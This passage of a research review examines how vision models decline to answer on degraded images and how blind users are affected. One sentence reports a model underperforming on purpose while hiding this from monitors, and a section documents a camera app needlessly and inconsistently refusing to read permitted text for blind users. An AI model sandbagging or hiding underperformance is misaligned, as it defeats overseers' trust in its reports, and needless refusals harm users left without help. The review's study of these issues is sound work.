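The form of the question had a surprisingly large effect. On a plain grey image, the four models in the table declined 85% to 100% of the questions asking what the object was. When asked whether it was a particular thing, such as a dog, they declined at most 3% of the time and nearly always said "no". If they had simply learned to decline whenever a picture was blank, they would have declined both kinds of question. "No" is defensible if the box looks empty, but the models also said it when the fog had hidden the object.

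The wording of the fifth option affected how often one model declined. At a visibility of 7.8 m, Qwen3-VL-2B declined 85% of the time when the option gave an unclear image as the reason, but 53% of the time when it read "I don't know".

### Making the model name what is missing

A model that has detected missing evidence should be able to identify what is missing. Researchers can check this in vision models using VAD-R, in which He and Chen labelled each unanswerable question with one or more of six kinds of missing evidence. However, a model can do well against these labels with a stock reason, since one that always gave lack of detail as its reason would be right about half the time. A model's decision to decline can also be independent of the reason it gives, as it was in the small model that He and Chen forced to decline.

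A stricter test would be to ask the model exactly which part of the image it cannot read, such as "the last two digits of the dose, under the glare", and then move the glare to see whether its explanation changes to match. This would catch a model that gives a stock reason, but it would not show that the unreadable part caused the model to decline, because the model could work out a reason after deciding.

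Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that a model's explanation for declining to answer can be unreliable. They gave three models true-or-false logic questions in text, with "Unknown" as a third option, then asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because of their own limits or because the question had no answer. Every question had an answer, but the models gave the second reason in at least 94.6% of cases.

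### Changing the penalty for mistakes

Under the reject rule, a model should decline more often as the penalty for mistakes rises. A model that has merely learned to decline when a prompt sounds stern will also decline more often, but the two models will differ in which answers they give up.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, then declines 40 of them when the penalty for wrong answers is raised. If it picks those 40 at random, it will still be right on about 70% of the other 60. If it declines the ones it is least sure of, its accuracy on the rest will rise, reaching 100% if all 30 mistakes are among the 40.

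The best evidence comes from text. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first recorded four models' confidence on four-option factual questions, with no option to decline. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining, and later told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. The models' initial confidence predicted which questions they would decline, and they also adjusted to the thresholds. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the alternatives, which included the question's topic and type. This comparison matters because a model might have learned to decline questions that merely look hard. Raising or lowering the confidence signal inside one model also changed how often it declined.

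For images, the stern prompt that Madhusudhan and colleagues used is a rough version of this check. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 decline far more of the unanswerable exam questions with almost no loss of accuracy on the answerable ones, so Sonnet was not declining at random. A fuller test would repeat Kumaran and colleagues' procedure with photos, state several numerical penalties, and include measured blur and glare among the alternative explanations.

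### Forcing a choice

After a model declines, the tester can insist on a best guess. If the model really has no answer, its guesses should be no more accurate than chance.

Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini in *JMed48k*. They removed the images from questions in Japanese medical licensing exams, collected 746 cases in which the models declined to answer, and told them to guess without the image. GPT-5 got 25.0% right and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, compared with about 20% for random guessing. On the image questions they had been willing to answer without the image, they were right roughly 64% and 62% of the time, going by the paper's final counts. The models had evidently declined questions they couldn't answer, and answered many that could be solved from the text alone.

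A missing image is the easy case. When there is an image, 20% is no longer the right comparison, because models can answer many image questions from the text alone, as Asadi and colleagues showed. The tester should therefore force a choice twice on the questions that the model declined, once with the image and once without:

information withheld = forced accuracy with the image − forced accuracy without it

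If the difference is close to zero, the image gave the model nothing that it could use.

Fauzan and Surya asked each model every question with and without the option to decline, so their results allow a rough version of this comparison. In fog with a visibility of 15.6 m, Qwen3-VL-4B was right on 74% of the questions when it had to choose, and declined 64% when it could. Even if it was right on all of the other 36% when it had to choose, it must also have been right on at least 59% of the questions it declined when it could (38 of every 64). The fourth column below gives this minimum for each model.

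| Model and photo | Right when forced | Declined when allowed | Declined questions right when forced | Right on a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, fog | 74% | 44% | at least 41% | 26% |
| InternVL3.5-2B, fog | 67% | 59% | at least 44% | 24% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, fog | 68% | 50% | at least 36% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fog | 74% | 64% | at least 59% | 30% |
| SmolVLM2, clear photo | 85% | 96% | at least 84% | 25% |

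All five models declined to answer questions on which they had gotten useful information from the image. This doesn't prove that they declined out of habit. A model that is 59% sure should decline if the penalty for a mistake is more than about 1.4 times the reward for a right answer. A person might also say that a shape in fog is too unclear to identify, and then guess correctly what it is.

SmolVLM2's behaviour is harder to defend, because the photos were clear and it was usually right when forced to answer. It may favour the last option in the list, which was always the option to decline. Shuffling the options would test this.

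In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-4B declined every question. When forced to answer, it was right 31% of the time, almost the same as on a blank image, so its "I can't tell" was accurate there.

Ling and colleagues' text experiment can be read in the same two ways. When they removed the "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined, against 50% by chance. The researchers conclude that the models had abstained because of a bias, not an inability to answer. But declining to answer with a 66% chance of being right is the right choice if a mistake does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

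When an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown" as an answer option, the models chose it almost as often. That looks like a reflex to having an extra option. But one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty", so it may have been expressing doubt in the only way the prompt allowed.

Forcing a choice also may not reveal a hidden answer. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (2026), the vision model InternVL2-8B judged whether images and text agreed. When the researchers removed the "inconclusive" option, the model reported a contradiction in at most 3% of cases in each of three test conditions, compared with 1.3% when the image and text did match. The researchers infer that the model was uncertain, not concealing what it saw, but a strong tendency to agree with the text would produce the same numbers.

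### Blindsight and feigned blindness

A person can honestly say "I can't see it" and then guess correctly. Some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when pressed to guess where a light flashed there, or which way something moved, they do far better than chance. Psychologists call this blindsight. Some argue that these patients do see faintly but have a strict criterion for saying so, which is again the distinction between sensitivity and willingness. Similarly, a vision model that declines and then chooses correctly may have information that affects its choice but not its decision to decline, or it may just have a strict cutoff for answering.

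Clinicians use forced choice to detect people who pretend to be blind or deaf. They might present one of two pictures 100 times and ask each time which one it was. Someone who sees nothing should get about 50 right. Someone who gets only 35 right has probably seen the pictures and avoided the correct answers, because chance alone rarely produces a score that low:

P(35 or fewer right) = Σᵢ₌₀³⁵ C(100, i) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

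Here C(100, i) is the number of ways to get exactly *i* of the 100 choices right.

A score below chance is weaker evidence of pretence for AI models than for people. JMed48k contains 52 chemistry questions whose answer options are drawings of molecules. Even with the images, all 19 models that Xun and colleagues tested scored between 0% and 9.6%, below the nominal chance rate of 17%. The researchers attribute this to the models choosing whatever seemed most plausible from the wording, which was usually wrong. A below-chance score shows that something is steering the model away from the right answer, but the cause could be misleading associations rather than intent.

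A score at chance does not rule out pretence, because a model that fakes carefully aims for 50 out of 100. In tests that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could underperform on purpose without revealing this in its written reasoning.

### Refusals worded as inability

A model may say "I can't identify the person in this photo" because the face is blurred or because a rule forbids naming people. Since a rule depends on the type of request rather than the image, a tester could keep the photo and ask about something equally hard to see that no rule covers, such as the pattern on the person's tie. The tester could also keep the request and sharpen the photo. If the model then describes the face in detail but still says it can't identify the person, poor sight is an unlikely reason. Forcing the model to choose an answer helps little, because a rule against naming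 someone also covers guesses.

*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) tested three open vision models that had been told to be safe and cautious. It counted any reply containing a phrase from a list of typical refusals as an abstention. The spread of the models' word probabilities was similar whether they answered or abstained, and the paper concludes that uncertainty alone can't explain the abstentions. One possible reason is that such a list can count both "I can't help with that" and "I can't make that out" as abstentions.

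The image can also affect refusals that have nothing to do with seeing. Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached a blank picture to text requests that never mentioned an image. The models' willingness to refuse clearly rose in 10 of 22 settings and clearly fell in 7. So if a model stops refusing after a tester swaps the photo, the first photo wasn't necessarily hard to see.

A developer can train the model to say when it is declining because of a rule, so that the user knows taking another photo won't help.

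### Whether the words match the model's confidence

Another approach is to compare the reply with the model's own confidence instead of with the image. Liu and colleagues distinguish factual calibration, where stated confidence matches accuracy, from faithful calibration, where it matches the model's internal confidence. For a reply of N sentences, each with a stated confidence *cᵢ* and an internal confidence *gᵢ*, they measure faithfulness as

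F = (number of sentences with |cᵢ − gᵢ| < τ) / N

where τ is the largest mismatch that still counts as agreement.

A model can be factually calibrated without being faithfully calibrated, and vice versa. For example, a model might be 95% sure of its reading for half of a set of medicine labels and 25% sure for the other half, and be right 95% and 25% of the time respectively. If it says "60%" for every label, its stated confidence matches its overall accuracy, so its factual calibration error is zero. But if faithfulness requires the stated confidence to be within 10 percentage points of the model's actual confidence in each label, its faithfulness is zero.

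By this standard, "I can't tell" is faithful if the model's internal confidence is low, but it is hard to know which measure of internal confidence to trust. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-4B's token confidence averaged 84% and its stated confidence 61%, yet it declined every question when it could. Either token confidence is the wrong measure of the model's internal state, or declining was unfaithful even though it was clearly the right thing to do.

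Kumaran and colleagues found a similar problem in text models. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they accounted for token confidence, and the activations just before the answer contained more information about confidence than either measure.

If a model is rewarded for matching a particular measure, as in Liu and colleagues' method, close agreement with that measure afterwards shows that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence. For that, a tester needs a measure that the reward didn't use, such as a probe.

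Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, used a control that helps to show whether a model has learned when to express doubt or only how to phrase it. He had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 text-only trivia questions ten times each, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. He trained a second copy on the same confidence values, shuffled among the questions. On new questions, the AUROC of the stated confidence, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.55 to 0.77 with the real values but was 0.50, or chance, with the shuffled ones. Practice in stating a confidence was therefore not enough to teach the model when its confidence should be low.

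The result is exploratory. Cacioli's planned version failed because it left out the questions the model usually got wrong, and so contained almost no examples of low confidence. The successful version nearly always gave its confidence as either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 percentage points. Cacioli also cautions that an improvement in stated confidence doesn't show that the model's underlying ability to judge itself has changed.

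The same control would also work for a vision model that is learning to decline. One copy would learn to say "I can't tell" about illegible labels, and the other about labels picked at random. If only the first copy could then separate legible from illegible labels, it would have learned more than the phrase. It might still have learned only to recognise glare, so both copies should also be tested on the photo where glare covers the barcode but the dose is readable.

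## What happens when people rely on these reports

Blind and low-vision people usually can't check a model's answer by looking, so studies of them show most clearly how wrong answers and needless refusals harm users.

### Photographs from people who couldn't check them

VizWiz began in 2011 as a phone app that let blind people photograph something, record a question about it and send both for an answer. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, turned 31,173 of these questions into a public dataset. Ten crowd workers answered each question, with instructions to write "unsuitable image" if the photo was too poor and "unanswerable" if it didn't contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the workers gave one of these replies.

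*Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) later added labels for what was wrong with VizWiz photos. Five crowd workers checked each photo for blur, bad lighting, bad framing, rotation and obstructions such as a finger over the lens, and noted whether the content was recognisable.

The public dataset leaves out many of the photos where mistakes matter most. To protect privacy, Gurari and colleagues removed photos showing things like prescriptions, bank statements and addressed mail. Medicine packages are also hard to photograph without sight. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packages were legible.

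VizWiz provided early evidence that artificial tests can mislead. Gurari and colleagues tried an existing method that had learned to spot questions unrelated to a picture. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones, was 30.6%, about the same as a random ranking. A classifier that used the VizWiz photos and questions reached 71.7%. Eight years later, Rep2Act had similar trouble with photos unlike those in VAD-R.

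Garg and colleagues tested newer models on 1,859 VizWiz photos of household products, all of which sighted people could identify. A description counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety.

| Photo | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One flaw | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
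| Blur and rotation only | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |

Many of the errors were specific and plausible. Gemini identified a can of kidney beans in a blurred photo as sliced strawberries in syrup, while Llama identified it as tomato soup and Molmo as turkey chili.

These figures show how much worse models do on real photos, but they don't measure honesty. The researchers prompted the models to avoid vague language and gave them no credit for admitting what they couldn't see. GPT-4.1 said that a partly visible can appeared to be tomato-based and that its brand was not fully visible, while Gemini called the same can Campbell's tomato soup. The researchers marked both answers wrong. Newer models have since replaced all four.

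*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) found that instructing models to abstain made them better at declining unanswerable questions. Garg and colleagues reported a best accuracy of 78% with such prompts.

### Two weeks with a camera app

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of errors in daily use. The researchers built an app modelled on commercial ones such as Seeing AI and gave it to 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks in late 2024. The app used GPT-4o to describe each photo in a sentence and then answer questions about it. The researchers judged that 549 of the 626 questions could be answered from the photos, and checked the replies to those.

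| Reply | All answerable questions (549) | Questions about text (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Right or partly right, nothing false | 63.0% | 41.0% |
| Contained false information | 22.2% | 34.6% |
| Declined | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| Ignored the question or failed technically | 4.0% | 6.4% |

A model that declined 11% of questions was less cautious than it appeared. All of these questions were answerable, and when the model declined to read text, it was mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, it gave a confident-sounding answer instead of declining.

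The refusals were also inconsistent. The app read one participant a letter about his salary but refused to read similar mail to another. It repeatedly refused to tell one woman about gender or eye colour, while two other participants got descriptions of their own appearance without difficulty.

False answers probably did these users more harm than refusals did. Users received 122 replies with false information and 59 refusals, so the refusals did more total harm only if the average refusal was more than twice as harmful as the average false answer. Some false answers gave the wrong medicine dose, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg, while a person who gets a refusal at least knows to ask someone else.

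People who ask someone else to read private text give up some privacy. In a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States, Garg and colleagues found that 56% would mostly or almost always use only AI to identify products when personal privacy mattered most. If a model needlessly refuses to read a letter about someone's salary or health, that person may have to show it to a neighbour.

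The reject rule gives a rough idea of how far GPT-4o was from a sensible threshold on text. GPT-4o gave 64 replies without false information and 54 with some. If partly right replies count as right, answering was worthwhile on average only if a mistake did less than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer did good. That might be acceptable for reading a shop sign but not a medicine dose.

The first one-sentence descriptions were much more reliable than the answers to questions, and 92% of them contained nothing false. Follow-up questions tended to be about small details, which are harder to get right. GPT-5.2 was also more open about blurred text in SciFigBench when it only had to describe the chart.

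### Errors that nobody noticed

Participants in the diary study gave a low trust rating to only 26 of their 446 completed entries. Low ratings typically followed mistakes they discovered straight away, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould, and the app answered no. He found out that it did only because a friend was nearby.

High trust in an app may therefore mean only that its users can't detect its mistakes. The study can't show how much harm the undetected mistakes did, partly because the researchers told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone. All 20 participants were experienced users of such apps, so beginners might notice even fewer mistakes.

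Garg and colleagues' survey has the same limitation. Respondents rated leaving out important information as the most frequent error, at an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Completely made-up descriptions averaged 2.7. But someone who wants to know a yoghurt's flavour notices when the description omits it, and has nothing to alert them when the model invents one. The survey therefore probably understates how often models make things up.

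Some respondents discovered errors by accident. One noticed that a prescription was taking too long to finish and called the pharmacy. AI described another's can of pears as peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic. Even so, more than half of respondents said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person, and 45% mostly or almost always relied on AI alone to read medicine labels.

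People can check these reports by touching or smelling the object, retaking the photo, or trying a second app. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research on these strategies that found errors were still hard to detect without sight.

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tried to make the second-app method quicker. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe nine difficult images three times. Fifteen blind participants then looked for unreliable claims in one description of an image, in a list of all nine descriptions of it, or in a summary of where those nine agreed and disagreed.

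| | One description | List of nine | Summary of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Part of the improvement is automatic, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and therefore more mistakes to find. Still, with the summary, participants flagged five times as many bad claims and fewer than three times as many sound ones. Disagreement between descriptions was the main clue in both conditions with several descriptions. Looking for disagreement, like other methods based on repeated answers, misses mistakes that all the models share.

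With only one description, participants had to judge by its style. They gave lack of detail as the reason for 13 of the 24 claims they flagged, and tentative wording for 5. A user who judges by detail may therefore trust a description with an invented dose more than an honest one such as "A bottle of tablets, but I can't read the dose."

### What users want from "I can't tell"

Laboratory tests generally count "I can't tell" as a success if the evidence is missing, but someone who needs the answer still has to get a better photo. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 63% of respondents usually needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted. When an app told them that a photo wasn't good enough, only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they knew why.

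Be My AI, a widely used photo-description service for blind people, may suggest taking a new picture or calling a sighted volunteer. Of the 47 people who commented on this feedback, 26 found it useful. The others often said that it didn't explain how to fix the problem. One pointed out that many users have been blind since birth and don't know how photography works. A reply such as "the label is cut off on the left, so move the phone left" would help them far more than one that only says the label can't be read. But the tests described earlier would mostly give both replies the same score.

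Participants in the diary study wanted hedged answers as well as refusals. One suggested "I can't be too sure", followed by the model's best guess. Another wanted "best-effort estimates with caveats" after the app had refused to describe emotion, gender and eye colour. Both requests support the ClueProbe researchers' case for letting models guess when they label their guesses as such.

People also want different amounts of caution for different tasks. *More Than Just Access* (2026) reports that blind and low-vision users' trust in AI tools depended on the stakes. It recommends a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation questions, which would in effect let the user set the penalty *k*. It also recommends that apps announce low confidence and technical failures aloud, because a blind user may not notice that a reply has stalled.

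### Illegible text in documents

A model reading a damaged document may fill the gaps with likely words. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, explains why this can go unnoticed. Many tests use clean scans of modern text, where knowledge of the language improves a model's score, but on a badly damaged page the same knowledge can lead the model to write fluent text that was never there.

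The standard measure of transcription, character error rate (CER), hides the problem. It counts the characters a model substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), and divides by the length N of the correct text:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a page of 1,000 characters includes a smudged "500", and the model transcribes everything else correctly.

| What the model writes for the smudge | Characters to correct | CER |
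|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Nothing | 3 | 0.3% |
| illegible | 9 | 0.9% |

As with accuracy-only grading, guessing pays: the invented dose gets the best score and the honest reply the worst.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to measure this kind of invention in *Seeing is Believing?*. They simulated blur, low contrast and obstructions on identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, and recorded pixel by pixel which text remained reliable. Their 7-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen2.5-VL, scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on accuracy without invented text. This suggests that training can reduce invention, but the damage was simulated, and a single accuracy figure can't show how much legible text a model wrongly reports as unreadable.

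That drawback matters because readers often want a model to fill a gap. Garg and colleagues tested models on a photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, with half of the M cut off. GPT-4.1 and Gemini restored the name correctly, while Llama and Molmo wrote "Aucinex". Guessing is safe and useful for a well-known brand, but nearby text rarely determines the missing digits of a dose or an account number. Wrongly marking those digits "illegible" makes someone check the original, whereas an invented digit may leave them with no reason to check.

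### Scans that can't support a diagnosis

A medical scan that is too poor to interpret should be repeated, but a model reading it has to notice the flaw first, and older models were unreliable at this. *DrVD-Bench* (2025) tested how well models judge the quality of medical images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70% overall, GPT-4o 66% and o3 62%, while guessing would score 49%. The three models scored 80% to 86% on noise, but no better than chance on the benchmark's other kind of flaw.

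Even a model that can judge image quality when asked may not mention poor quality when asked for a diagnosis. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, for a diagnosis. The model gave one in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When told to describe the image before deciding, it abstained in 72%. Describing first had also helped an older Qwen model in Wang and Nalisnick's study. But every image in the MedGemma test had its lesion covered, so the 72% may partly reflect a general reluctance to diagnose.

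A better design includes images that still support an answer. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) compares three versions of each case: one with the lesion erased, one with a control edit, and an unedited image that never had a lesion. The control edit helps rule out the possibility that the models are only reacting to signs of editing. The paper reports that the models' answers persisted after the lesion was erased.

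A model may also point out a problem with an image and answer anyway. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), researchers replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with a blank one. The model pointed out the blank image on 35 questions but abstained on only four to six. Some of its answers may have been reasonable, because the written case history can be enough for a diagnosis. But the model abandoned its few abstentions when the researchers pressed it to reconsider. A clinician who pushes back on "I can't tell" might get a diagnosis without supplying any new evidence.

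These studies used stored images and didn't follow patients, so they can't show which error does more harm in a hospital. Rejecting a usable scan causes delay and perhaps another scan. An invented finding can lead to a biopsy or treatment that the patient didn't need, and a missed one can delay treatment for cancer. For most scans, inventing a finding is probably more harmful than rejecting a usable scan, but in an emergency a needless repeat could be dangerous.

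### How people respond to stated doubt

An honest expression of doubt helps only if people act on it. In experiments with text questions, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people looked up the answer about 90% of the time when the model expressed doubt. They relied on the model nearly 90% of the time when it expressed confidence, and also when it gave a plain answer with no sign of confidence or doubt. A vision model that says "500 mg" without qualification will therefore probably sound sure, even if its developers didn't intend that.

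Hedging can also make people more doubtful in general without helping them tell good answers from bad. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which users were less confident and accepted answers less often when replies began with "I'm not sure". In another study it describes, people's decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases the AI was unsure about. A blind person who hears that glare may have hidden a digit has a similar problem, unless the app also offers a way to check the digit.

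Numbers work somewhat better than vague phrases. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared four ways of presenting an AI's uncertainty. When people saw calibrated frequencies, they adjusted their reliance more appropriately to the AI's uncertainty. But people relied too much on wrong recommendations under all four. Neither this study nor the text experiments tested clinicians, who might respond differently because they can examine the scan themselves.

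People can learn how reliable a model's hedges are, at least when they get feedback. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, users of a well-calibrated model learned to interpret its expressions of confidence after about 20 rounds. Those who started with an overconfident model did not fully correct their expectations, even after about the same number of rounds with calibrated answers. Blind users rarely get this feedback, and one participant in the diary study had gradually stopped checking the app's answers because earlier ones had seemed accurate.
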